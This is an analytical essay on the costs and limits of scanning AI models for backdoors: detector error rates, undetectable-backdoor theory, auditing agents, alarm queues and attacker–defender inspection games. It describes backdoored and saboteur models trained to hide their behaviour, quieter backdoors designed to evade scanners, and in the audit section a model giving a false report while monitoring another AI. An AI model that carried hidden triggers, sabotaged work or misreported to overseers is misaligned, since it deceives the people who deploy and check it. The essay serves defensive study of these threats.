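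BAIT did less well on other people's models. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own fixed-reply backdoors and reported detection rates of 43%, 77% and 92% for three model families. On a fourth family, it didn't finish within 24 hours. The exact figures are doubtful, because the team was promoting a competing scanner and the percentages don't match whole numbers of models, given that each family had 6 or 12 backdoored ones. Still, a detector can have a perfect record on one collection of models and miss many backdoors in another, even when the backdoors are of the same general kind.

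Accidental backdoors may cause some of the alarms on clean models. The programme found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers could exploit some of these trojans.

### False alarms from a different training recipe

The false-alarm rate can also depend on which clean models are used. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a test that examines a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. It compares the weights with those of the original model and measures how strongly the changes affect each word fragment in the vocabulary. A fragment that stands out compared with several clean fine-tuned models may be part of a trigger. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked fragment belonged to the trigger.

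To decide whether a model has a backdoor at all, Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among some clean models set aside for this purpose. Every backdoored model scored above the threshold, but so did two clean models, at 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold. These two were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The original false-alarm rate was measured only on models trained in one way.

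Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size reduced the false alarms from two in six clean models to none in six, and the test still flagged every backdoored model in that experiment. A company that downloads a model may not know its learning rate or much else about how it was trained, so other differences in training could cause false alarms that nobody has tested for.

The next table shows how high the false-alarm rate could be despite a clean test result. The last column assumes this maximum rate and a prior probability of 1%.

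| Test | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Highest plausible f | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed replies | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% | 4.1% |
| Berta and colleagues, one of the best settings | 14 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 19% | 5.0% |
| Khilar, after rescaling | All | 0 of 6 | 39% | 2.5% |

These figures are pessimistic, and the true false-alarm rates are probably much lower. But even these figures hold only if the clean models in the test resemble the one the company wants to scan. Khilar's experiments all used one artificial question-answering task and models of up to about 500 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

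### What theory rules out

Pichler and colleagues prove that no detector can work against every possible backdoor, except when the data are extremely simple. They define a detector's error as the average of its miss rate and its false-alarm rate:

error = ½[(1 − h) + f] = (1 − J)/2.

This gives equal weight to clean and backdoored models, as if p were 50%. The scanner in the worked case has an error of 12.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

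In Pichler and colleagues' setup, an attacker replaces part of the training data with samples from a different distribution, and the developer trains the model normally. The detector doesn't have access to the attacker's distribution, but it does have access to the training data and the exact distribution of clean data, which makes the problem easier. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible data points, every detector does no better than guessing on at least one combination of clean data and backdoor.

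When the number of possible data points is finite, universal detection needs a training set whose size grows roughly with the square root of that number. There are 256^784, or about 10^1,888, possible greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades. The training set would therefore need about 10^944 pictures, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Scanning can still be useful, because the theorem is about the worst case, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detectors have succeeded in particular situations. But the theorem does mean that every detector depends on some assumption about the attacker, whether or not its designers state it. For instance, the scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues assumes a fixed trigger and a model that has memorised its poisoned examples.

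Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, in particular kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. According to Khilar, their proof covers two simple kinds of two-layer network with random features. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer, including one related to the "learning with errors" problem behind much of modern cryptography. Later researchers extended the idea to larger image models, and for some networks even a tester with unlimited computing power would fail. For a truly undetectable backdoor, h equals f at every threshold, so both likelihood ratios are 1 and the company's estimate would stay at 1% after either an alarm or a pass.

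All these results assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that backdoors planted through poisoned training data are different because the model has to learn to recognise the trigger from examples. The attack fails if the trigger is too hard to learn, and someone with the weights can in principle reconstruct any trigger the model does learn. If Kaneko is right, a pass should reassure the company more about poisoned public data than about an anonymous uploader who had complete control of the weights.

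### When real attacks differ from the test attacks

A published hit rate usually covers only backdoors that researchers made. The h in the expected-loss formula is the share the scanner would catch of the backdoors this company might face, and nobody has a representative sample of those.

Scanners have done poorly on unfamiliar kinds of backdoor. Berta and colleagues tried several established detectors on their semantic backdoors. DFTND classified every model trained on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small images) as clean, so its J was 0. K-Arm, which looks for small trigger patterns, had a J of 0.36 on normally trained CIFAR-10 models and about 0 on models trained to resist small changes to their inputs. Berta and colleagues say the TrojAI leaderboard had no semantic attacks, so a good result there would not have revealed this weakness. Most scanners also failed to flag the BadBone models,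 a set of backdoored models from 2026.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a premise of the Microsoft scanner, that a backdoored model will reveal its trigger when it generates text freely. The trigger was a tone of obsession with Harry Potter in the prompt. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. A scanner that depends on repeated strings would therefore have had little evidence of the trigger to use, though the researchers tested only one model and did not run all of the scanner's steps.

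Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out the trigger from a known harmful action. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Microsoft also says its scanner may miss some other types of trigger, such as those a developer inserts to identify its own model, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

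A company can allow for this by dividing possible backdoors into types. If type i makes up a share wᵢ of the backdoors it might face, and the scanner catches a share hᵢ of them, then

h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Suppose half of the possible backdoors resemble those in the test, where the scanner catches 80%. The scanner can't detect the other half, so it flags those models only as often as clean ones, 5% of the time. The overall hit rate is then 42.5%. At a prior probability of 1%, the chance of a backdoor after an alarm falls from 13.9% to 7.9%, and the chance after a pass rises from 0.21% to 0.61%.

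After the model passes the scan, about 83% of the remaining probability of a backdoor comes from the type the scanner can't detect. Another scanner of the same kind would do little to reduce that probability. The company would do better to use a scanner that works on a different principle, or to limit the model's permissions.

The shares wᵢ are guesses, but they may not need to be accurate. At a prior probability of 1% and a hit rate h of 42.5%, scanning has an expected loss of $7,580, compared with $9,000 for repairing the model. Repair becomes cheaper only if h falls below about 27%. The company can therefore be quite unsure of h and still be right to scan, but it shouldn't put much trust in a pass.

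## What does it cost to investigate a false alarm?

In the worked case, an investigation costs $20,000. A thorough investigation of a flagged model might have four steps. The hours in this table and all the prices that follow are invented.

| Step | What it could show | Staff hours | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check provenance | Whether anyone changed the file after the developer signed it | 8 | 0 |
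| Reproduce the suspected trigger | Whether it reliably changes the model's behaviour | 24 | 50 |
| Compare the weights with the base model's | Whether the changes look like ordinary fine-tuning | 16 | 50 |
| Train a comparison model on trusted data | Whether a clean model reacts to the trigger in the same way | 32 | 500 |

Investigators can stop as soon as they prove a backdoor exists. If a strange phrase makes the model run an outside script 99 times in 100, they don't need to train a comparison model. But no single step can prove that a model is clean, so a false alarm will often go through all four steps. False alarms may therefore cost more to investigate than real ones. About 86% of the alarms in the worked case are false, so the company should set I close to the cost of a full investigation.

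An investigation also takes a lot of time. Before launch, it delays whatever the company hoped to gain from the model. If the model is already in use, the company may have to switch it off.

| Cost | Alarm before launch | Alarm on a model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, 80 hours at $120 | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| Computing, 600 GPU hours at $4 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Delay, five days at $1,600 | $8,000 | None |
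| Lost service, five days at $6,000 | None | $30,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $42,000 |

A company that keeps the previous version of a model can go back to it during the investigation. The loss from interrupted service is then limited to the value of the new version's improvements.

### Repeating part of the training

Training a second model from scratch could cost as much as training the first. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper check for customers who outsource their training. One cloud provider trains the model in short stretches, and the customer has other providers repeat some of them. Honest providers that start from the same weights should return models that behave alike, so a model that behaves differently suggests that its provider is training in a backdoor. In a test where half of the providers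 were malicious, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones.

If the customer repeats m stretches of k steps each, and uses n providers in total, the extra training is

m × k × (n − 1) steps.

One image classifier was trained in 45 stretches of 2,000 steps each. Having two extra providers repeat five of those stretches would add 20,000 steps, or 22% of the original training. Having them repeat all 45 would triple the total cost of training. Comparing the models they return would add to that cost.

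Repeating only a few stretches can miss tampering. If an attacker could plant a lasting backdoor by tampering with a single step, the five repeated stretches would have only an 11% chance of including that step. Jia and colleagues point out that models tend to forget a backdoor during later training unless the attacker keeps reinforcing it, and this repeated tampering would give the customer more chances to catch it.

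The customer needs the training data, the training procedure and several providers that aren't working together. A company that downloads a finished model usually lacks the data and the procedure, so its comparison model will match less closely, and some of the differences it finds will come from the training procedure.

### How often investigators find the problem

Some evidence comes from alignment auditing, which means searching a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Researchers test auditors with a game in which one team trains a model to have a known problem and the auditors try to find it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described giving human teams a game like this, using a model trained to keep a goal secret. Human success rates are hard to measure this way because people can't play the same game again once they know the answer.

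AI agents can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave the same game to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. The agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. A company with a downloaded model may do worse, because the researchers had used the same game while developing the agent. Searching the training data was also important to winning, and the company may not have that data.

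*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and had extra training not to confess it. The agent wrote about 25,000 tokens per run and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

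The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models also had the stronger training against confessing. An investigator won't normally know which kind of model they have.

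Running the agent again is cheap. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 25,000 tokens cost 25 cents, plus the cost of running the tools and the target model. But repeated runs on one model tend to succeed or fail together. With chat alone, the agent found one of the behaviours in 60 of 64 runs and another in only 17 of 64. The benchmark had an answer key for checking the agent's guesses, but a company's staff would need to test all ten themselves. At two staff hours per guess, that would cost $2,400 per run.

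These success rates don't directly predict success at investigating backdoors. Many of the behaviours in the benchmark appear in ordinary conversations, so they may be easier to find than a backdoor with a rare trigger. On the other hand, some scanners give investigators a candidate trigger, which the agent didn't have. All 56 models had a behaviour to find, so the results also can't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

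Anthropic did include clean models in another test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two was hard to find among thousands of transcripts. The auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

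Two hours of an auditor's time would cost $240 at the rate above, but this was a fairly easy case. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and the auditor was an experienced researcher who already had the automated system in place. The benign models also showed warning signs. One of them gave a false report while it was supposed to be monitoring another AI system, and Treutlein and colleagues say a real audit would have followed up on signs like this. A company would have to pay for that extra work even though the models were benign.

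### When the investigation is inconclusive

The scanning formula assumes that an investigation always reaches the right answer. Suppose instead that investigators wrongly clear a share u of the backdoored models that the scan flags. For each one, the company faces the expected loss from an attack, qL, when it should have paid S for a replacement. This adds

ph × u × (qL − S)

to the expected loss of scanning. At a prior probability of 1%, with u at 30%, the extra cost is 0.008 × 0.3 × $940,000 = $2,256. The expected loss of scanning rises from $4,130 to about $6,390.

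Investigators can also reject a clean model. If they do this to a share v of the clean models that the scan flags, the company pays for replacements it doesn't need, which adds

(1 − p)f × v × S.

With v at 10%, this comes to $297, for a total of about $6,680. S should include anything the company loses by settling for its second choice of model.

Investigators who require less evidence to reject a model will clear fewer backdoored models but reject more clean ones. In the worked case, wrongly clearing a backdoored model costs the company $940,000 on average and wrongly rejecting a clean one costs $60,000, so investigators should lean towards rejection.

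A model that investigators clear may also be less safe than it seems. If they miss 30% of real backdoors (u = 30%) and never reject a clean model, a flagged model that they clear still has a 4.6% chance of containing a backdoor, more than four times the chance before the scan. The company should repair such a model before using it, because repairing is cheaper than deploying as is whenever the probability is above 0.89%. Investigators would have to miss no more than about 5.5% of real backdoors for a flagged model that they clear to fall below that level.

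The company therefore has several ways to handle an alarm:

| Response to a flagged model | Expected loss at p = 1%, u = 30% |
|---|---|
| Repair it straight away | $3,760 |
| Investigate, then repair it if the investigators clear it | $4,641 |
| Replace it straight away | $5,950 |
| Investigate, then deploy it as is if the investigators clear it | $6,386 |

On these figures, the company shouldn't investigate. Repairing straight away was already slightly cheaper when investigations were conclusive, and missed backdoors add to the cost of investigating. If the company has no repair that works, it must choose between the last two responses, and investigating is cheaper only if investigators miss fewer than about 24% of real backdoors.

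### A thousand alarms a day

A scan of one model raises at most one alarm, but a detector that checks every query can raise an alarm on any of them. On a service with one million queries a day, almost all of them clean, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms daily. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 83 person-hours and cost $10,000 a day.

Real detectors can be much noisier than that. In *SpecGuard*, a detector with its threshold set to catch 95% of triggered queries also flagged between 3.3% and 9.7% of clean ones, depending on the backdoor. On the same service, that would be 33,000 to 97,000 false alarms a day.

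The detector measures disagreement between the main model and its draft model during speculative decoding, a method for speeding up language models. The draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects each one. A query sets off an alarm when its acceptance rate falls too far below normal.

The normal acceptance rate depends on what users ask for. It averaged about 0.83 on clean maths problems but about 0.68 on clean requests to summarise news articles, because there are many reasonable ways to word a summary. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 0.67 while most of its customers are doing maths. If some of them start asking for summaries, the detector could flag nearly half of those requests, even though the model hasn't changed. The company therefore has to keep recalibrating the threshold on recent traffic, which adds to its running costs.

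Averaging over several queries from the same user can reduce the noise. In the tests, averaging over five queries perfectly separated clean from triggered traffic when every query in a triggered group contained the trigger. But a single triggered query among 100 clean ones would barely move the average, so a company worried about one damaging command still has to check queries individually.

*SpecGuard* recommends treating an alarm as a reason for triage rather than as a diagnosis. The service could send each flagged query to a safer model. If that costs one cent per query, 33,000 to 97,000 false alarms a day would cost about $120,000 to $354,000 a year. The expected loss from deploying the model in the worked case is $10,000 at a prior probability of 1%, so a filter this noisy wouldn't be worth running on a service this large. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, rerouting would cost about $3,650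 a year and could be worthwhile if the filter still caught most triggered queries.

### Queues and alarm fatigue

When people review the alarms, the cost of each one depends on how many others are waiting. A simple queueing model treats the whole team as one very fast reviewer. If alarms arrive at random at an average rate of a per day, and the team can handle an average of c per day, the average time from alarm to decision is

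1 / (c − a) days.

A team that can handle 1,100 alarms a day finishes reviewing an alarm about 14 minutes after it arrives, on average, when 1,000 arrive a day. With 9% more alarms, or 1,090 a day, the average rises to 2.4 hours. Above 1,100, the backlog keeps growing. Legitimate users have to wait if the service withholds flagged answers until someone has reviewed them, but if it releases them immediately, the attack may be over before anyone looks.

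A team that can't review every alarm also catches fewer triggered queries. Suppose it reviews 1,100 alarms a day, picked at random, and ignores the rest. If the detector flags 95% of triggered queries but raises 33,000 alarms a day, the team would catch only about 3% of triggered queries. With a stricter setting that flags 70% and raises 1,000 alarms a day, the team would catch the full 70%, because it could review every alarm.

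Alarm fatigue could lower the hit rate further. Somebody who has dismissed 999 false alarms may not look carefully at the next one. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect employees who misuse their access, cites a related experiment by Safi and Browne. In that experiment, recent incidents changed how people checked for threats, and extra protection made people monitor less, though it still helped overall. The experiment didn't test people reviewing AI alarms, so a company would do better to measure its own team by occasionally slipping a known triggered query into the queue.

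### How many false alarms to accept

Mehrani and colleagues also calculate how many false alarms an organisation should tolerate. In their model, the organisation sets up honeypots (decoy files or controls that nobody needs for ordinary work) and flags an employee who interacts with them a set number of times. With more honeypots, the organisation catches a malicious employee sooner but also flags more innocent people by accident. The cost of a false alarm covers the investigation, the disruption and the lost productivity.

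With one malicious employee among five, the expected cost is

damage per unit of time × expected time before the threat ends + 4 × cost of a false alarm × probability of flagging an innocent employee.

The model chooses the number of honeypots and the length of monitoring that minimise this cost. In one of their scenarios, where two interactions trigger an alarm, the results were:

| Damage per unit of time ÷ cost of a false alarm | Chance of catching the malicious employee | Chance of flagging each innocent employee |
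|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 3% |
| 1 | 98% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 58% |

When damage is expensive compared with false alarms, the cheapest policy flags more than half of the innocent employees. The inputs are illustrative, and the model assumes that one employee in five is definitely malicious. An organisation with a much lower prior probability of malice should tolerate far fewer false alarms. The model also treats the honeypots themselves as free, which favours policies that use many of them.

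The same pattern appears in the worked case when the investigation cost changes. These are the expected losses at a prior probability of 1% for the three scanner settings described earlier, assuming once more that investigations are conclusive:

| Investigation cost, I | Strict (1% false alarms) | Medium (5%) | Loose (17%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $4,892 | $3,095 | $2,395 |
| $20,000 | $5,178 | $4,130 | $5,586 |
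| $100,000 | $6,450 | $8,730 | $19,770 |

A company that can investigate an alarm for $2,000 should use the loose setting, and one that pays $100,000 should use the strict one. Cheaper investigations therefore save money on each alarm and let the company catch more backdoors.

Mehrani and colleagues also compare flagging an employee at the first interaction with waiting for a second. Waiting cut the expected cost by a median of 74% when false alarms were expensive relative to damage, but raised it by a median of 9% when damage was expensive. A company that monitors queries must similarly choose whether to act on a user's first alarm or wait for another. Waiting is probably acceptable if the model only writes text for people to check, but a coding agent could do the damage on the first triggered query.

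## What changes when the attacker reacts to the defender?

The expected-loss formulas treat p as fixed, like the chance that a new pump has a cracked valve. Inspecting pumps doesn't change how often valves crack. But a backdoor exists because somebody decided to plant it, and that person may take the company's defences into account, so p can depend partly on what the company does. If suppliers know that the company scans every model, some who would have planted a backdoor won't bother. That may push p below 0.20%, where scanning costs the company more than it saves in the worked case. If the company then stops scanning, planting a backdoor becomes attractive again.

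Attackers can change the hit rate too. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020) tested a standard spam filter on ordinary spam and then on spam with one extra word that is common in legitimate email. The filter caught 81% of the ordinary spam but only 50% of the altered spam, so relying on the first test would have overstated the hit rate against attackers who adapt.

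### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Counterterrorism analysts have argued about this problem for years. Several methods for deciding which US infrastructure to protect use the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. The expected loss of deploying a model, pqL, has the same form.

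Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the formula ignores correlations between them, and that the resulting scores can't show how best to divide a budget. He also thinks analysts should model how intelligent attackers pursue their goals with the information they have, rather than assign probabilities directly to their actions.

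The correlation problem also arises with backdoors. Suppose a company has two deployments, with an average p of 1% and an average L of $5 million. With q at 0.2, multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $10,000 per deployment. But if attackers prefer the more valuable target, p might be 1.9% where L is $9 million and 0.1% where L is $1 million. The averages of p and L are the same, but the average expected loss is $17,200.

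Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that an estimate can also change the behaviour it predicts. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, an attacker who sees the list might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences there, which would make the ranking wrong. Another attacker, unsure what would work, might choose whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would come true.

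Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may do research of their own. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. The attacker can try only one, and chooses after finding out whatever they can. The last column follows from their figures:

| What the attacker can find out first | Chance of trying A | Chance of trying B | Chance of a successful attack |
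|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 72% |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 72% |

An undefended attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut the toll to 100,000 for one of the two attacks, or to 200,000 for each of them. If the attacker can't learn anything, the defender should concentrate on attack B. If the attacker can find out whether B would work, splitting the defence saves more lives on average (576,000) than concentrating on B (540,000).

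In Brown and Cox's numbers, successful attacks are more common in the bottom row than in the top row. This suggests that the defender's risk is not lowest in the bottom row, although Brown and Cox say it is. The bottom row has a 28% chance of no attack, but research lets the attacker give up on attempts that would have failed. Someone with a copy of the company's scanner could do similar research on a backdoored model before releasing it.

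Past data can mislead a defender as well. Brown and Cox give an invented record of attacks by elite and ordinary attackers:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen defences against A. But B works about twice as well as A for both groups, so attackers will succeed more often if the new defences push them towards B.

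Brown and Cox were responding to *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), which defended expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Ezell and colleagues argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, whether the subject is a terrorist or a reactor. They accepted that terrorists adapt to defences, and suggested game theory as one of several additional tools. Ezell later replied to Brown and Cox that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale.

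In a rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox reply that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. Both points are right, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads people in practice. An analyst who models the attacker instead also still has to guess the attacker's goals and information.

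An analyst can also keep the formula and let the threat vary. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, do this by estimating how attractive each attack would be to the adversary after a security investment. Cox instead prefers two-level optimisation, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence with the best result.

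### A small inspection game

Suppose a supplier can plant a backdoor at a cost of c and gains G if someone exploits it. The company scans a share s of its models, picking them at random. The scan catches a backdoor with probability sh, and the supplier then gains nothing. The supplier's expected profit from planting a backdoor is

qG(1 − sh) − c,

so the supplier breaks even when qG(1 − sh) = c, or

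s = (1 − c/qG) / h.

Let G be $500,000, so that qG is $100,000, and let c be $40,000. With the worked case's hit rate of 80%, the supplier breaks even when the company scans 75% of its models. The next table gives the average results when each side makes a definite choice:

| | Company scans | Company deploys without scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier plants a backdoor | Supplier loses $20,000, company loses $264,500 | Supplier gains $60,000, company loses $1,000,000 |
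| Supplier sends a clean model | Supplier gains nothing, company loses $1,500 | Neither gains or loses |

In every box of this table, one side would do better by switching. If the company always scans, the supplier does better by sending clean models. The company then has no reason to scan, and once it stops, the supplier does better by planting backdoors again.

In the stable outcome, both sides are unpredictable. The company is willing to scan only some models if scanning and not scanning cost it the same, which happens when the probability of a backdoor is at the break-even value of 0.20%. The supplier is willing to plant backdoors only some of the time if the company scans exactly 75% of models. These rates form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

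The company's scanning rate and the supplier's backdoor rate each depend on the other side's payoffs. If the supplier's expected gain, qG, doubles to $200,000, the company has to scan every model, but the supplier still plants backdoors in 0.20% of them.

The attacker's reaction can reverse earlier advice. When p was fixed, restricting the coding agent's permissions cut both L and the expected loss of deploying it by 90%. But the restrictions also raise the break-even probability to about 3.0%, so in equilibrium the supplier plants backdoors about 15 times as often, and the company's expected loss rises from about $2,040 to about $2,960 per model.

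That result depends on the supplier's gain staying the same. If the restrictions also cut G by 90%, qG is only $10,000, and no supplier would pay $40,000 to plant a backdoor. A company should therefore favour precautions that reduce the attacker's gain, such as removing the agent's access to customer data. Insurance reduces the company's loss but leaves the attacker's gain unchanged.

### When scanning can't deter an attack

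Planting a backdoor may cost far less than $40,000. If c is $100, about what the cheapest demonstrations have cost, the formula gives a scanning rate of 125%, which is impossible. Even if the company scans every model, the scanner misses 20% of backdoors, so the supplier makes an average profit of $19,900. In this example, scanning alone can deter only suppliers whose costs are above qG(1 − h), or $20,000.

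Scanning may still be worthwhile, because it catches 80% of the backdoors. It just doesn't make them rarer.

A penalty can deter suppliers when scanning alone can't. If a supplier loses an additional amount F when the company catches a backdoor, the break-even scanning rate is

s = (qG − c) / [h(qG + F)].

With c at $100 and F at $400,000, the company needs to scan only 25% of its models. F could be a deposit, the value of future business or the cost of a lawsuit. This works best on a named supplier with a contract, because an anonymous uploader may lose only an account.

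One company's scanning also has less effect on an attacker who has many targets. Suppose a supplier spends $40,000 on one backdoored model and several companies download it. Each company that misses the backdoor is worth $100,000 to the supplier. If the companies don't warn one another and there are only two, both must always scan to make the supplier break even. If there are three or more, the supplier expects to profit even when they all always scan. A company that downloads a popular model should therefore assume that its own policy has almost no effect on p.

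### When few suppliers are malicious

Most suppliers wouldn't plant a backdoor no matter how much they stood to gain. Let m be the share who would if they stood to gain from it. Then p can't be higher than m, even if every supplier in that share attacks.

If m is 0.1% in the worked case, scanning costs $1,763 per model and deploying costs $1,000, so the company should never scan, even though every malicious supplier will then attack. This holds whenever m is below 0.20%.

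If m is 1% and c is $40,000, the equilibrium is the same as before. The company scans 75% of models, and 0.20% of all models contain backdoors, so each malicious supplier plants one about 20% of the time. If c is $100 instead, malicious suppliers attack every time, so p is 1% and the company should scan every model, as in the original worked case.

The company should also never scan when c is greater than qG, because even a supplier who was sure to avoid a scan would lose money. The same is true when the possible loss is so small that the company wouldn't act on a confirmed backdoor, as with the classifier that sorts support emails.

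### An attacker who can make the backdoor less conspicuous

So far the supplier has chosen only whether to attack. A supplier may also be able to make a backdoor harder to detect by accepting that it will work less often. Using a score to decide whether a model is clean or backdoored is a hypothesis test. When the attacker can choose the kind of evidence the test uses, the problem becomes an adversarial hypothesis-testing game.

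Suppose a quieter backdoor halves the hit rate to 40% and also halves q to 0.1. If the company scans 75% of its models, the ordinary backdoor earns the supplier $40,000 before costs and the quiet one earns $35,000. If the company scans every model, the ordinary one earns $20,000 and the quiet one $30,000. The supplier should switch to the quiet backdoor when the scanning rate is above about 83%. A company that scans everything would then face a 6% chance of a successful attack for each backdoored model it receives, rather than the 4% it expected from its test results.

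The company can respond by changing its threshold. Scanning just enough clean models to make an attack unprofitable costs

(1 − c/qG)(K + fI) / h

per model. For the three scanner settings described earlier, with c at $40,000, this is $700 for the strict setting, $1,125 for the medium one and $2,600 for the loose one. The strict setting is cheapest because it causes so few false alarms, but the company has to scan every model, and a supplier with slightly lower costs would still attack. The medium setting leaves more room for error.

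*Strategic safeguarding* (Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar trade-off in real networks that read handwritten digits. The attacker adds a faint pattern to some training images of the digit 3, so that the network learns to read other digits with the pattern as 3s. The defender estimates the pattern and subtracts it from incoming images. A stronger pattern makes a better trigger but is easier to estimate. Subtracting too much damages ordinary images.

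The attacker's payoff is

u = ASR × 1[CA > 0.9],

where ASR is the attack success rate and CA is accuracy, both measured after the defence. The last term is 1 if accuracy is above 90% and 0 otherwise, because the defender rejects a network that is too inaccurate. The defender's payoff is −u. This makes it a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses.

In the simplest version, the attacker chooses the pattern's strength during training and during use, and the defender chooses how much to subtract. A second version lets the attacker choose how many training images to alter. A third also lets the defender choose what share of incoming images to filter. Kallas and colleagues trained a small network for each combination of choices, then calculated the equilibrium.

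Neither side usually did best by using its full power. In one simple game, with the pattern in half of the training 3s, the attacker used a very faint pattern 91% of the time and stronger ones otherwise. The defender subtracted very little 72% of the time and used the maximum 27% of the time. Letting the defender choose which share of images to filter reduced the attacker's equilibrium payoff in all three comparisons:

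| Pattern | Defender filters every image | Defender chooses the share |
|---|---|---|
| Wave | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| Ramp | 0.106 | 0.097 |
| Wave, but the defender expects a ramp | 0.119 | 0.095 |

(The paper prints these payoffs as negative numbers, which its own definition doesn't allow.)

Payoffs of about 0.1 may mean that the attack had almost no effect. In one equilibrium, the network classified 10.0% of clean images as 3s, and 10.3% of images with the trigger. The network was 97.8% accurate on clean images, so it couldn't have misclassified 10% of them. The count must include genuine 3s, which make up about a tenth of the digits.

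The payoff also leaves out most of the costs in an expected-loss estimate. Kallas and colleagues exclude the cost of planting the backdoor and running the defence, which they consider minor. The payoff doesn't penalise the defender for a fall in accuracy from 99% to 91% or for rejecting the network. In one equilibrium, the defender's own filter reduced accuracy to 81%, so the defender rejected the network and the attacker scored zero. The paper counts this kind of outcome as a win for the defender, but in the worked case giving up a model costs $60,000.

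The attacker in this game can't choose not to attack, so the game can't show whether a defence would deter anyone. Kallas and colleagues acknowledge that a zero-sum game misses cases where both sides lose, and suggest more general games as future work.

### Putting probabilities on the attacker's choice

To solve the inspection game, the company needs to know c and G, and the supplier needs to know the company's costs. Game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic in security, where adversaries try to hide information, and propose adversarial risk analysis instead.

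In this approach, the company doesn't look for an equilibrium. It treats the attacker's costs, gains and beliefs as uncertain, gives probabilities to the possibilities, and works out what each possible attacker would do in response to each defence. For the inspection problem, this gives

p(s) = m × Pr[qG(1 − sh) > c],

where the probability reflects the company's uncertainty about the supplier. The company then chooses the scanning rate with the lowest expected loss.

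Suppose 1% of suppliers are malicious, a successful backdoor is worth the same to all of them, and qG is $100,000. The company thinks planting one would cost $100 for 10% of these malicious suppliers, $40,000 for 60%, and $70,000 for 30%. The suppliers know the scanning rate and attack only if they expect a profit.

| Scanning rate | Suppliers who still attack | p | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
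| 0% | All malicious suppliers | 1% | $10,000 |
| 37.5% | Those with costs of $100 or $40,000 | 0.7% | $5,628 |
| 75% | Those with costs of $100 | 0.1% | $1,572 |
| 100% | Those with costs of $100 | 0.1% | $1,763 |

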